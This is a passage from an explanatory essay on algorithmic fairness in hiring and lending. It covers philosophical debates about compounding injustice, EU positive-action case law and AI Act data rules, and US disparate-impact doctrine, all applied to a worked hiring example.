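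Evidence is less decisive about single parents. Researchers can measure how much raising children alone affects repayment, but this doesn't settle whether a mother should be disadvantaged because she chose to have children. Binns notes that some philosophers reject choice as the test, because people who freely give up a lucrative career to help others shouldn't end up much worse off.

Roemer traces many such disagreements to the question of when in a person's life the playing field should be level. If it should be level at birth, the applicants' unequal training is part of the unfairness. If it need only be level on the day they apply, the firm may judge them on that training. A panel that reassessed the firm's old applicants could discover that 400 of the women were suitable, and a study of their schooling might show that another 100 would have been suitable with equal training. Neither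 finding would settle whether the firm should set α at 0.5 or at 0.

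## Whether a decision-maker must correct injustice that others caused

The hiring firm could accept that the women's unequal training was unjust and still deny that it has to do anything about it. The firm can hardly deny responsibility for the half of the gap that arose because its own recruiters turned away 100 suitable women. But it didn't run the schools or decide who got trained. It wants people who can do the job, and its information about who can may be accurate.

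### Compounding an earlier injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that people have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice, even if they had no part in it. People compound an injustice when they treat it or its immediate effects as their reason for acting, and the action makes the harm of that injustice worse or longer-lasting.

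One of Hellman's examples is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse, who is more likely than other women to die in the coming year. A life insurer that charges her more for that reason adds a financial harm to the physical one. Another is Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because an unjust distribution of money left her school in a poor state. An employer that rejects her is responding to her lack of skills rather than to her schooling. Hellman thinks the employer still compounds the injustice, because it chose its hiring criteria in a society where schooling is unequal.

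Making a victim of injustice worse off does not by itself compound the injustice. In an earlier chapter, *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), Hellman considers an entrepreneur who opens a shop near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new shop worsens the harm of the robbery, but the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if the robbery or the competitor's resulting weakness was a reason for opening there.

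Applied to the hiring firm, the argument runs as follows:

1. There is a moral reason against any action that compounds an injustice.
2. The unequal training was unjust, and it left 100 women without skills they would otherwise have had.
3. If the firm rejects those women for lacking the skills, they lose a job as well, and an effect of the injustice is the firm's reason for rejecting them.
4. The firm therefore has a moral reason not to reject them.

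Other reasons can outweigh this one, such as the firm's need for people who can do the work. Hellman accepts that her principle may help only applicants who fall slightly short of their competitors. She thinks it should prevail in Amy's case, but an insurer that was the only one to act on it could lose customers to cheaper rivals, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary. She cites a count of 42 American states that ban at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

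The principle covers both measurement bias and life's bias. Better measurement would help the women whom prejudiced recruiters underrated, but it would not help Aliyah, whose low test score is accurate. Finding new predictors may not help much either. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using income because employers' racism has lowered Black applicants' pay. The lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead, but racism may have affected all three.

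### Objections to the principle

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), Benjamin Eidelson agrees with Hellman that an accurate prediction can be morally objectionable, but he explains her examples differently. Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and many people think it is worse to burden someone in that position, whatever the cause. An insurer that uses abuse to set prices may also seem to accept the abuse.

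Eidelson separates this second concern from compounding by imagining a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalisation about Black candidates' qualifications that is true only because of racism in the United States. The rejection seems wrong in the same way as Hellman's cases, although the employer hasn't added to any earlier injustice against her.

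If these two concerns explain the examples, the principle doesn't extend to ordinary tests of merit. Suppose a state refuses early release to prisoners whose personality tests show a tendency to violence, and one prisoner has that tendency because he was abused as a child. The state would care about violence even in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson denies that it is using the abuse against him. The hiring firm could likewise say that it would care about skills even if injustice had not affected who has them.

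Hellman replied that compounding an injustice is wrong regardless of what it expresses, and that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions. The prisoner example isn't a very good test of those intuitions, because the danger to the public could outweigh a real but weaker reason to release him. A better test would compare two job applicants who fall equally short of a firm's requirements and are equally badly off, one because of an unjustly funded school and the other because of a childhood illness. Hellman's principle gives the firm a reason to favour the first, although she leaves open that there may also be a similar reason not to compound misfortune. The first applicant has an extra complaint, but it seems to be against whoever underfunded the school, and it is hard to see why the firm should have to answer it.

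In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks a different duty explains such examples better, namely a duty not to further harm people whom injustice has already left worse off. A duty to avoid becoming implicated in injustice may also play a part. On this view, the cause of a low score matters less. A woman whom injustice has left poor, but who lacks the skills for an unrelated reason, would have the same claim as Aliyah, since losing the job hurts her just as much. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, he argues that decisions made with algorithms rarely violate some versions of Hellman's duty. For example, a version that prohibited only acting on the injustice itself would apply to Amy's insurer but not to a firm that looks at test scores.

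### Patterned inequality

Eidelson's alternative starts from the harm inequality does when it follows lines such as race or sex. Employers use the visible trait as a proxy for ability, and people who expect rejection invest less in their skills, as in Coate and Loury's model. Where social networks are segregated, one person's bad luck reduces the opportunities of their friends and relatives. Stigma then makes the rest of society less inclined to help. Selecting people accurately on merit sustains this pattern, because earlier disadvantage affects who has merit.

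Prediction makes this worse. Even members of a disadvantaged group who would be among the best performers tend to look less promising beforehand, because they have less in common with the other top performers. A firm that picks the applicants who seem most likely to do well will therefore choose fewer of them than a firm that knew in advance how each applicant would perform.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) compares Hellman's and Eidelson's accounts as explanations of what can be wrong with relying on accurate data about an unjust world. In the hiring example, they favour different interventions:

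| Rule for 800 places | Men | Suitable women | Women who would be suitable with equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw lots among suitable people | 444 | 356 | 0 |
| Rank men and women separately | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Choose as if training had been equal | 400 | 320 | 80 |

Ranking men and women separately achieves demographic parity, but the 44 extra places go to women who can already do the job. None of the 100 women who lost their chance through unequal training benefits, so the firm compounds that injustice as much as before. Hellman's principle gives the firm a reason to prefer the last rule, but that rule would hire 80 people who can't yet do the work, which is a strong reason against it. Eidelson's concern is how many women hold these jobs, and ranking separately raises that number without making the people hired less suitable.

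Eidelson's case for reducing the inequality would be just as strong if it had come about innocently. But his argument depends on the intervention working. If relaxed lending criteria led many new borrowers into bankruptcy, his argument could favour the original criteria, even though they produced a larger racial gap.

It also leaves unclear how much any one firm has to do. Thousands of hiring decisions can add up to an unjust pattern even if none of them is wrong alone, and 800 jobs will barely change it. Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton similarly object that a fairness metric can measure how far decisions are from those of a fair world without identifying who is responsible for correcting the difference. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people who take part in an unjust social structure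 share responsibility for changing it, even if they aren't to blame for it. Young's view gives the firm some responsibility but doesn't determine how much.

### Whether following the record is neutral

Wachter and colleagues, and Weerts and colleagues in their work on the law, reject the defence that a firm copying old decisions is changing nothing and leaving social questions to others. The firm chose which label to predict, which features to use and how many people to hire. Each option gives jobs to different people, and copying old decisions is one of those options. If the old decisions were unfair, their age alone doesn't justify copying them.

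This argument shows that preserving a gap needs a justification, but not that preserving it is wrong, because the argument applies equally to every alternative. Demographic parity also gives jobs to some people rather than others and rests on a moral judgement. If lack of neutrality made a policy wrong, the firm would have no permissible way to hire anyone.

Whether preserving the gap is wrong depends on the firm's justification. The firm has almost no justification for the half that comes from prejudice, since the women it rejected could do the job. It has a real justification for the half that comes from unequal training, which is that it needs the skills. Someone who thinks this insufficient has to explain why, perhaps with Hellman's principle or Eidelson's account of patterns.

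The argument changes where the burden of proof lies. Once a firm is building a model, it has no default option of not interfering, although people often treat preserving bias as that default and correcting it as an interference that needs special justification.

### The case against correction

A suitable man who loses a place has the most direct complaint. He didn't arrange the women's training, and he may have gone to a school as bad as Aliyah's. Of the 100 men who lose places under parity, 56 would have had them only because the recruiters were prejudiced against their competitors. Those 56 have little to complain about, but the other 44 have a stronger case.

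The firm could tell those 44 men that a woman who became suitable despite worse training may have more talent or determination than a man who became suitable with better training. This is a good answer if it is true, but the firm would need evidence that talent or determination matters to the job beyond the skills it already measures. Without that evidence, the firm is making a few men compensate for an injustice that society as a whole should correct. It would be fairer for the firm to create 100 more places or pay for training, if it can afford to.

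Some people would add that the best-qualified applicant deserves the job. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Eidelson uses "merit" for whatever qualities serve the purpose of a position, rather than for personal worth. On this view, an applicant can expect the firm to follow its announced criteria and to have good reasons for them, but has no claim to criteria that suit him. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly starts from the idea that fairness means not being arbitrary. A published policy of giving some weight to unequal opportunities needn't be arbitrary. But the policy must still fit the purpose of the job, so a hospital can't appoint an untrained applicant as a surgeon to make up for his bad schooling.

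Another worry is that adjusting predictions can mislead people. If an engineer raises a borrower's predicted chance of repayment from 60% to 75% to close a gap between groups, the bank and the borrower may both believe the false number. Sandra Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that equalising criminal risk predictions across racial groups is superficial at best and counterproductive at worst. She locates the problem in prediction itself, because any method that uses the past to predict the future will carry past inequality forward.

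The best answer is to keep the forecast accurate and change how people use it. Eidelson cites economists who recommend leaving the prediction alone and setting different cut-offs for each group. Mayson would have courts respond to risk with support instead of detention where they can. A high risk of missing a court date could then lead to a reminder or a lift to the hearing. Keeping the forecast accurate also means correcting labels distorted by prejudice, since a score that understates women's suitability is already wrong.

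It is also hard to know whom an injustice has harmed. Of the 600 unsuitable women in the pool, only 100 would have been suitable with equal training, so when the firm rejects one of the 600, there is a one in six chance that she lost the job because of unequal training. Hellman replies that people should act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely a rejection is to compound an injustice, the stronger the reason against it. At one in six, the reason is fairly weak. A man from a badly funded school might have a stronger claim, so the firm would do better to ask about schooling than to rely on sex alone.

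Eidelson avoids the problem because his argument doesn't require the person who benefits to have been wronged. He accepts that, as a result, some people who are just as badly off will get no help, because hiring them wouldn't change the pattern. That may be tolerable in a public policy with good overall effects, but it does little to justify the policy to the people it passes over.

The last objection is that a firm's engineers lack the authority to correct injustice that others caused. Nobody elected them, and a setting such as Zehlike and colleagues' θ can redistribute thousands of jobs without public debate. Different firms would also choose different settings, according to their owners' politics. But following the record is a choice too, so this objection can't show that engineers should always preserve a gap. It does give engineers a reason to publish what they chose and why, and legislatures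 a reason to decide the larger questions. The objection is weaker when the firm is correcting its own recruiters' prejudice, because a firm needs no public mandate to stop repeating its own mistakes.

### What the public prefers

Public opinion bears on whether a firm or government has the authority to impose a correction, though it can't prove that the correction is just. In a 2019 experiment by Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause, participants compared algorithms that predicted criminal risk or skin cancer. Demographic parity matched their choices better than the other fairness metrics did, even after the researchers explained the alternatives.

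In another experiment from 2019, Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked people how to divide a sum between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. Participants tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those rates over giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate or splitting it equally. When the researchers revealed the applicants' race, participants were more willing to give the whole sum to the applicant with the higher rate if that person was Black.

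Surveys about employers seem to show less support for correction. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 74% of Americans said that employers should consider only qualifications in hiring and promotion, even if this led to less diversity. These results don't strictly conflict, since the questions differ. A person can want equal outcomes from an algorithm and still dislike an employer considering race. But the difference makes it risky for a firm to claim public support based on one survey.

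### Looking beyond the metric

Some critics think that choosing between metrics is too narrow a response to injustice. Green (2021), in *Impossibility of What?*, calls the dominant approach "formal" because it focuses on whether a particular decision treats people fairly. In his "substantive" alternative, one starts with the social hierarchy behind the decision, then asks which reforms would reduce it and whether an algorithm would help.

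The impossibility theorems show that a court using risk scores to decide whom to jail before trial must choose between calibration and equal error rates if rearrest rates differ between racial groups. Green would ask why the rates differ and why a high score should lead to jail. The theorems would still hold, but reducing poverty or over-policing could narrow the difference in rates, and jailing fewer people before trial would make the remaining errors less harmful.

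In the hiring example, this approach would have the firm or the government train the 100 women before the next round of hiring. Then 500 men and 500 women would be suitable, and choosing on merit would no longer favour men. Everyone who objects to parity on grounds of merit or honesty could accept that. But training takes time, and the firm still has 800 places to fill now, so Green's approach supplements the choice of metric more than it replaces it.

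Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang go further in their 2021 article on "algorithmic reparation". They argue that fair machine learning suffers from "algorithmic idealism", the assumption that better mathematics can remove inequality. They start instead from intersectionality, the idea that forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine and can't be understood separately. They propose reparative algorithms designed to undo such disadvantage, and want developers to abandon systems that can't. The method Wyllie and colleagues tested for selecting training examples is one attempt to put algorithmic reparation into practice.

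In the ordinary sense, though, a wrongdoer owes reparation to the people it wronged. Schools and governments owe more for the unequal training than the firm does. The firm does owe something to the 100 suitable women its recruiters rejected, but they are not among the new applicants, so a corrected model would give jobs to other women. To make amends to the women it rejected, the firm would have to find them and offer them a job or compensation.

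## European law: a duty to correct, and limits on preference

European Union law bans practices that put women at a disadvantage without good reason, but it also limits how far an employer may favour women to make up for that disadvantage.

### The legal case against preserving a gap

Wachter and colleagues argue that firms in the EU should avoid bias-preserving metrics when they make decisions about people. Their argument has four steps:

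1. EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, not just formal equality.
2. An accurate model that satisfies a bias-preserving metric will often reproduce the inequality in its training data. In a field with a history of unjustified inequality, this gives a rejected applicant a prima facie case of indirect discrimination, meaning enough evidence for a court to presume it.
3. The burden of proof then shifts to the firm, which must rebut the case or justify its practice as necessary and proportionate.
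4. A practice is not necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. Bias-transforming metrics are better suited to promoting substantive equality, so a court could see them as the less harmful option.

They argue that a firm using a bias-preserving metric takes on an avoidable legal risk and should have its justification ready before anyone sues. They do not claim that these metrics are illegal. Good intentions are no defence, because discrimination under EU law does not require intent.

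They also offer developers a checklist of four questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are you only diagnosing disparities, without making substantive decisions about individuals? | Use either kind of metric | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Will the system make decisions in an area with known, unacceptable historical inequality? | Go to question 3 | Investigate first, then use either kind |
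| 3. Does the local law promote only formal equality? | Use either kind | Go to question 4 |
| 4. Does the local law promote substantive equality? | Use a bias-transforming metric | Use either kind |

On the second question, they advise developers to assume that inequality exists unless they can disprove it or a court has already found it justified. The hiring firm would answer no, yes, no and yes, and end up with a bias-transforming metric.

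Wachter and colleagues also accept bias-preserving metrics when the label is known exactly, such as the result of a biopsy that a doctor has already ordered, or when a system is meant to replicate society's biases so that researchers can study them. They see some value in these metrics where nobody has yet decided which biases a system should have, because the metrics at least help to keep the system from making things worse.

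The checklist leaves out the exception for exact labels. Healthcare has a long history of inequality, so a developer predicting biopsy results in the EU would give the same answers to the four questions as the hiring firm and be directed to a bias-transforming metric, which is unnecessary here by the article's own account. Adding a question about how reliable the labels are would fix this.

### Testing the argument

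Many legal scholars accept that European non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, though some complain that neither the legislature nor the courts have defined the term clearly. But that aim does not necessarily oblige everyone to pursue it. Wachter and colleagues concede that there is not yet a general duty to prevent inequality, except in a few narrow cases such as reasonable accommodation for disabled workers. Some scholars think the ban on indirect discrimination implies a broader duty, even for institutions that did not cause the inequality.

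The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected something close to that in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986). An employer had excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme, which could be indirect discrimination if far more women than men worked part-time. But Weerts and colleagues point out that the court refused to make the employer design its scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying. By the same reasoning, the hiring firm must drop an unjustified practice that hurts women, but it does not have to make up for their unequal training.

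The second step is plausible because it requires little evidence. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* says that an applicant needs to raise a reasonable suspicion that a practice disadvantages a protected group, and can do so without statistics. Wachter and colleagues go further, saying that the applicant need only show significant past disparity in the field. That inference seems hasty, because a model trained on one firm's records learns that firm's practices, which may be better or worse than its competitors'.

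The metric also adds little to her case. The firm's legal problem is the gap between the first model's selection rates, 53% and 27%, which she can point to whatever metric the firm used. Enforcing equalized odds would have narrowed that gap. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the same argument applies to models trained without any fairness constraint.

EU anti-discrimination directives also don't cover every gap between groups. At work, they protect people from discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. Income isn't protected, so a bank whose model repeats an old gap between rich and poor applicants doesn't have to justify that gap under these directives unless it also follows a protected attribute.

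The fourth step compares kinds of metric, but a court would compare particular ways of hiring. Wachter and colleagues consider bias-transforming metrics less harmful because they let a firm choose which biases to keep. That choice doesn't help a rejected woman if the firm chooses badly. For example, conditional demographic parity that conditions on the old recruiters' interview ratings would reproduce most of the gap.

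The alternative must also achieve the firm's aim. Suppose that aim is to fill 800 jobs with people who can do them, and the firm can find out who is suitable. A lottery among suitable people then achieves the aim as well as copying the old decisions does, and with a smaller gap. Copying is therefore not necessary, and the argument succeeds in this case.

But ranking men and women separately would also fill every job with a suitable person, and it would leave no gap, so a court that looked only at necessity might seem to require it too. The obstacle is that separate ranking gives suitable women priority over equally suitable men.

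### Four cases on preferring women

Giving a woman priority because she is a woman treats a man less favourably because of his sex. That is direct discrimination, which an employer cannot justify outside a few exceptions. One exception is positive action, which means measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. EU law lets member states adopt such measures but does not generally require them to. Four judgments define how far the measures can go in employment. Poe and El Mestari draw different conclusions about algorithms from these judgments than Weerts and colleagues do.

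In *Kalanke* (1995), Mr Kalanke and Ms Glissmann applied to manage a section of the parks department in Bremen, Germany. Management wanted Mr Kalanke, but the staff committee objected, and a conciliation board found the two equally qualified. A Bremen law gave women priority in such cases wherever they were under-represented, so Ms Glissmann was due to get the job. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not allow a rule that gave women automatic and unconditional priority. In its view, such a rule replaces equal opportunity with the result that equal opportunity is supposed to produce.

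Two years later, in *Marschall*, the court accepted a similar rule because it contained an exception, which lawyers call a saving clause. A male teacher in Germany who applied for promotion was told that the post would go to an equally qualified woman, since fewer women than men held posts at that grade. But the rule allowed the authority to choose a man if reasons specific to him tilted the balance in his favour. The court agreed that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes, so equal qualifications do not guarantee equal chances. It allowed the priority on condition that every candidate gets an objective individual assessment, using criteria that do not discriminate against women.

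*Badeck* (2000) concerned rules for public employment in the German state of Hesse. The court let the state reserve training places for women where they were under-represented, and guarantee interviews to women who met all the conditions for a post. Neither measure determines who gets the job, and training gives people qualifications they can later use to compete for one. The court also allowed minimum percentages of women in academic posts, based on women's share of the graduates or students in each discipline, but again ruled out automatic preference.

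The strictest ruling came the same year in *Abrahamsson*, a case about a professorship at the University of Göteborg in Sweden. The selection board preferred Mr Anderson to Ms Destouni on scientific merit, but after taking positive action into account, it ranked her first, him second and Ms Fogelqvist third. Ms Destouni withdrew, and the university appointed Ms Fogelqvist, saying that the difference between her and Mr Anderson was not large enough to make her appointment unobjective. The court ruled that an employer may not prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man, even if the difference is small or the policy covers only a limited number of posts.

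The court's case law on such preferences concerns only sex, and scholars debate whether it would treat race or disability the same way. Each country also decides whether its positive action rules cover private employers, so in some countries the hiring firm may not be able to rely on the exception.

### Group thresholds as quotas

If the firm sets a lower cut-off score for women, a man and a woman with the same score can get different decisions because of their sex. Weerts and colleagues expect the court to treat such thresholds like quotas. The preference is automatic, which *Kalanke* forbids. If the scores measure qualifications well, it can also put a less qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man, which *Abrahamsson* forbids.

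They argue that the problem can also arise without visible thresholds. When base rates differ, a method that trains a model to satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds has to skew the model's classifications, which creates a "hidden" quota. This claim is a little too sweeping, since a firm can sometimes narrow a gap by dropping an unnecessary requirement and applying the same new rule to everyone. But the argument shows that bias-preserving methods are not automatically safer. For example, the lottery that enforced equalized odds on the firm's first model took places from 84 men who would have kept them had they been women.

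Poe and El Mestari go further and conclude that unlawful discrimination is probably already taking place, because some commercial hiring systems remove data or change the training objective to bring selection rates closer together.

Weerts and colleagues think an algorithmic preference could be lawful if it worked only as a tie-break. For instance, the firm could treat candidates as equally qualified when their scores differ by no more than 0.05, and prefer women within that range. It would have to meet several other conditions:

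- Women are under-represented in the job, and the firm can show this in relation to the pool of applicants.
- The preference is proportionate to the under-representation.
- A person reviews the candidates' individual circumstances and can choose a man instead. The review has to be effective, rather than a routine approval of the model's choice.

Deciding what counts as a tie is difficult. If a woman scores 0.90 and a man 0.92, he appears better qualified, but the difference may be well within the model's margin of error. If scores within a fixed distance of each other count as tied, 0.90 may tie with 0.94, and 0.94 with 0.98, even though 0.90 does not tie with 0.98. The firm would need to set score bands in advance and defend their width with evidence of the scores' accuracy.

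Poe and El Mestari think an automatic tie-break between equally qualified candidates could be proportionate, while Weerts and colleagues expect the Court of Justice to strike down any automatic preference. *Marschall* requires an assessment of each candidate, which supports the second view. Data protection law also supports it. In *Schufa*, the court held that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if it played an important role in a bank's choice, so a final human sign-off may not stop a decision from counting as automated.

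### Three neutrality fallacies

Weerts and colleagues accept these limits but deny that most fairness interventions should have to meet them. An intervention looks like a preference only when compared with a starting point assumed to be neutral. They identify three such assumptions, which they call fallacies.

The training data may not be neutral. If a recruiter's prejudice led him to underrate women, his decisions were discriminatory, and so is a model that reproduces them. Ignoring sex would leave men with an unfair advantage. Correcting the labels that record his decisions requires some awareness of sex, but it gives women no advantage over equally suitable men. Weerts and colleagues classify this correction as preventing discrimination because it stops the firm from treating equally suitable people differently.

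This is the most persuasive part of their reply, but it covers fewer methods than it may seem to. Weerts and colleagues warn that when measurement bias explains only part of a gap, enforcing demographic parity can overcorrect and so become positive action. They prefer a better label, better data collection or an explicit model of how the label errors arose.

Some predictive models are less accurate for minority groups, so models can't be assumed to be neutral. Giving a minority's examples more weight in training can improve a model's predictions for that group without making them worse for anyone else, so nobody receives a preference. A model can sometimes use the protected attribute directly for the same reason. For example, heart disease can look different in women, and a diagnostic model that knows a patient's sex may recognise it more often.

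But using a protected attribute can be unlawful even if it makes a model more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex as a proxy for driving behaviour or life expectancy when setting premiums. Weerts and colleagues think a model that adds points just for belonging to a group would usually be unlawful for the same reason. A hiring firm that raised every woman's score to offset its recruiters' prejudice would therefore take a bigger legal risk than one that reassessed applicants individually.

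The last is that decisions based on accurate predictions are neutral. Some clinics predict which patients will miss appointments and double-book their slots. When everyone turns up, patients from groups with a higher predicted risk wait longer. Researchers found that a schedule designed to minimise the wait of the worst-off group reduced this disparity at a similar cost. Even with perfect forecasts, someone has to choose between such schedules. Weerts and colleagues argue that avoiding discrimination includes considering how each option affects protected groups.

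### The Breeze ruling

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, has accepted some of this reasoning. The developers of Breeze, a Dutch dating app, were concerned that its algorithm recommended dark-skinned users and users of non-Dutch origin less often than others. They asked the institute whether adjusting the algorithm to recommend these users as often as others would be preferential treatment. In 2023 the institute answered that it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to act.

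The ruling shows that an organisation can have a duty to correct a model even when the disparity starts with other people's choices, here the preferences of the app's users. Weerts and colleagues describe the problem partly as one of accuracy, which would make Breeze's correction a repair to a faulty model. By amplifying those preferences, the algorithm could make its estimates of a match less accurate for the affected users.

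It is less clear how much the ruling helps the hiring firm. The institute's opinions do not bind courts, and Breeze, as a dating app, has no equivalent of the better-qualified candidate in *Abrahamsson*. An employer may have to pass over such a candidate to achieve equal selection rates.

### Where correction becomes preference

Applied to the hiring firm's 800 places, the case law and the reply by Weerts and colleagues suggest these answers:

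| Policy | Men | Women | Likely legal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old decisions | 500 | 300 | Indirect discrimination, unless the firm can justify it |
| Correct the labels and draw lots among suitable people | 444 | 356 | Prevention of discrimination |
| Give suitable women priority over equally suitable men | 400 | 400 | Positive action, and unlawful if automatic |
| Choose as if training had been equal | 400 | 400, of whom 80 can't yet do the job | Unlawful preference |

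The line falls between the second and third rows, and roughly matches the difference between measurement bias and life's bias, because the court starts from people's current qualifications. A firm may have to correct mistakes about those qualifications, but it is not allowed to override real differences in them. For the 100 women who missed out on training, *Badeck* suggests a remedy of reserved training places rather than reserved jobs.

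Weerts and colleagues object that this distinction is artificial. They argue that present qualifications reflect past inequality, so using them as the baseline also treats the status quo as neutral. They are right that the baseline is a choice, but a court that rejected it would need another, and one that ignored who can do the job today would be hard to reconcile with *Abrahamsson*.

A real firm also can't tell where correction ends and unlawful preference begins, so if it aims for demographic parity, it may give unlawful preference without knowing. If a rejected man sued, the firm's best defence would be evidence from a panel that reassesses past applicants.

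Weerts and colleagues propose changing the law to replace the duty not to discriminate with a duty to take active steps against discrimination. Developers would have to justify their choice of label and decision rule, and take unequal accuracy into account. The existing duty to accommodate disabled workers offers a model for this change.

### Sensitive data under the AI Act

A firm can't check its model for racial bias without some information about race. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion but not sex. The hiring firm can therefore compare men and women under the ordinary rules, but it needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

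The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems, such as those for choosing job applicants, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Providers are the organisations that develop these systems or have them developed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened that permission. The European Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited, as the National Law Review reported. The final text still requires the processing to be strictly necessary. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), took effect three days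 later.

The Omnibus deleted the old provision, Article 10(5), and replaced it with a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, as well as providers of AI systems and models that are not high-risk. They all have to meet the same conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
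- The organisation limits reuse of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and records who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Extending the permission to deployers matters because they often hold the data. A firm that buys a hiring model has data on its applicants that the vendor may lack, and it can't simply send the vendor their ethnic origin. The firm could use applicants' ethnicity to audit or retrain the model and then delete the data. Separate cut-offs for each ethnic group would be harder to reconcile with the conditions of strict necessity and deletion, because the firm would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model.

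Article 4a permits the use of data but does not authorise preferential treatment. A firm that lawfully finds a gap between ethnic groups must still comply with non-discrimination law when it closes that gap. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, the article explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

Article 10 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2026, a developer of hiring software may therefore use sensitive data to correct bias, but the AI Act does not yet require the developer to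 check for bias.

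## United States law: correction as discrimination

In American law, the rough counterparts to direct and indirect discrimination are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans both in employment, covering race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The two bans can conflict, because an employer that changes a practice to avoid a disparate impact may be acting because of race or sex. Since 2025 the federal government has argued that correcting a gap between groups is often itself discrimination.

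### The four-fifths rule

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had asked workers for a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements hurt Black applicants, and neither had much to do with performance at work. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to such claims, describes how a case now proceeds:

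1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, federal agencies check whether a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. This rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the agencies adopted in 1978.

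| Policy | Men, of 1,000 | Women, of 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's first model | 530 | 270 | 0.51 |
| Copy the old decisions | 500 | 300 | 0.60 |
| Draw lots among suitable people | 444 | 356 | 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |

The lottery among suitable people happens to meet the four-fifths threshold exactly, because 40% of the women and 50% of the men are suitable. If only 350 women had been suitable, a lottery free of prejudice would have failed the test. The rule is also only a screen, so under the Guidelines a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is large enough in statistical and practical terms.

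At the second step, the hiring firm would need evidence that its model's scores relate to the job. Under the Guidelines it could, for example, show that the scores predict important parts of people's work. Accurately predicting the label "was hired" doesn't show this, because the label records what recruiters did. At the third step, a rejected woman could point to a skills test that fills all 800 places with suitable people and leaves a smaller gap.

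### Classification and subordination

Lawyers disagree about whether equality forbids sorting people by race or sex, whichever group benefits (anticlassification), or keeping a group in a lower position (antisubordination). Under the antisubordination view, a neutral rule can be wrong and a group-conscious remedy can be right. The Supreme Court has moved towards anticlassification, and two of its decisions matter most for models that take account of group membership.

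*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from promotion exams that New Haven gave its firefighters. Black candidates passed at little more than half the rate of white candidates, well below the four-fifths threshold. Fearing a disparate impact claim, the city threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Court ruled for them because an employer that takes such a step on the basis of race needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, and the city had little beyond the statistics. By the same reasoning, the hiring firm's ratio of 0.6 would not be enough on its own.

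The Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A firm is arguably designing a test when it compares models on its old files and picks one before scoring any new applicant. If it instead changes the model after scoring the new applicants and seeing too few women on the list, its position is closer to New Haven's.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court rejected societal discrimination as a justification but left room for remedying specific, identified violations of the law. The hiring firm's own prejudiced rejections might qualify as such violations, but unequal training elsewhere would not. However, the decision concerned race in college admissions and did not interpret Title VII.

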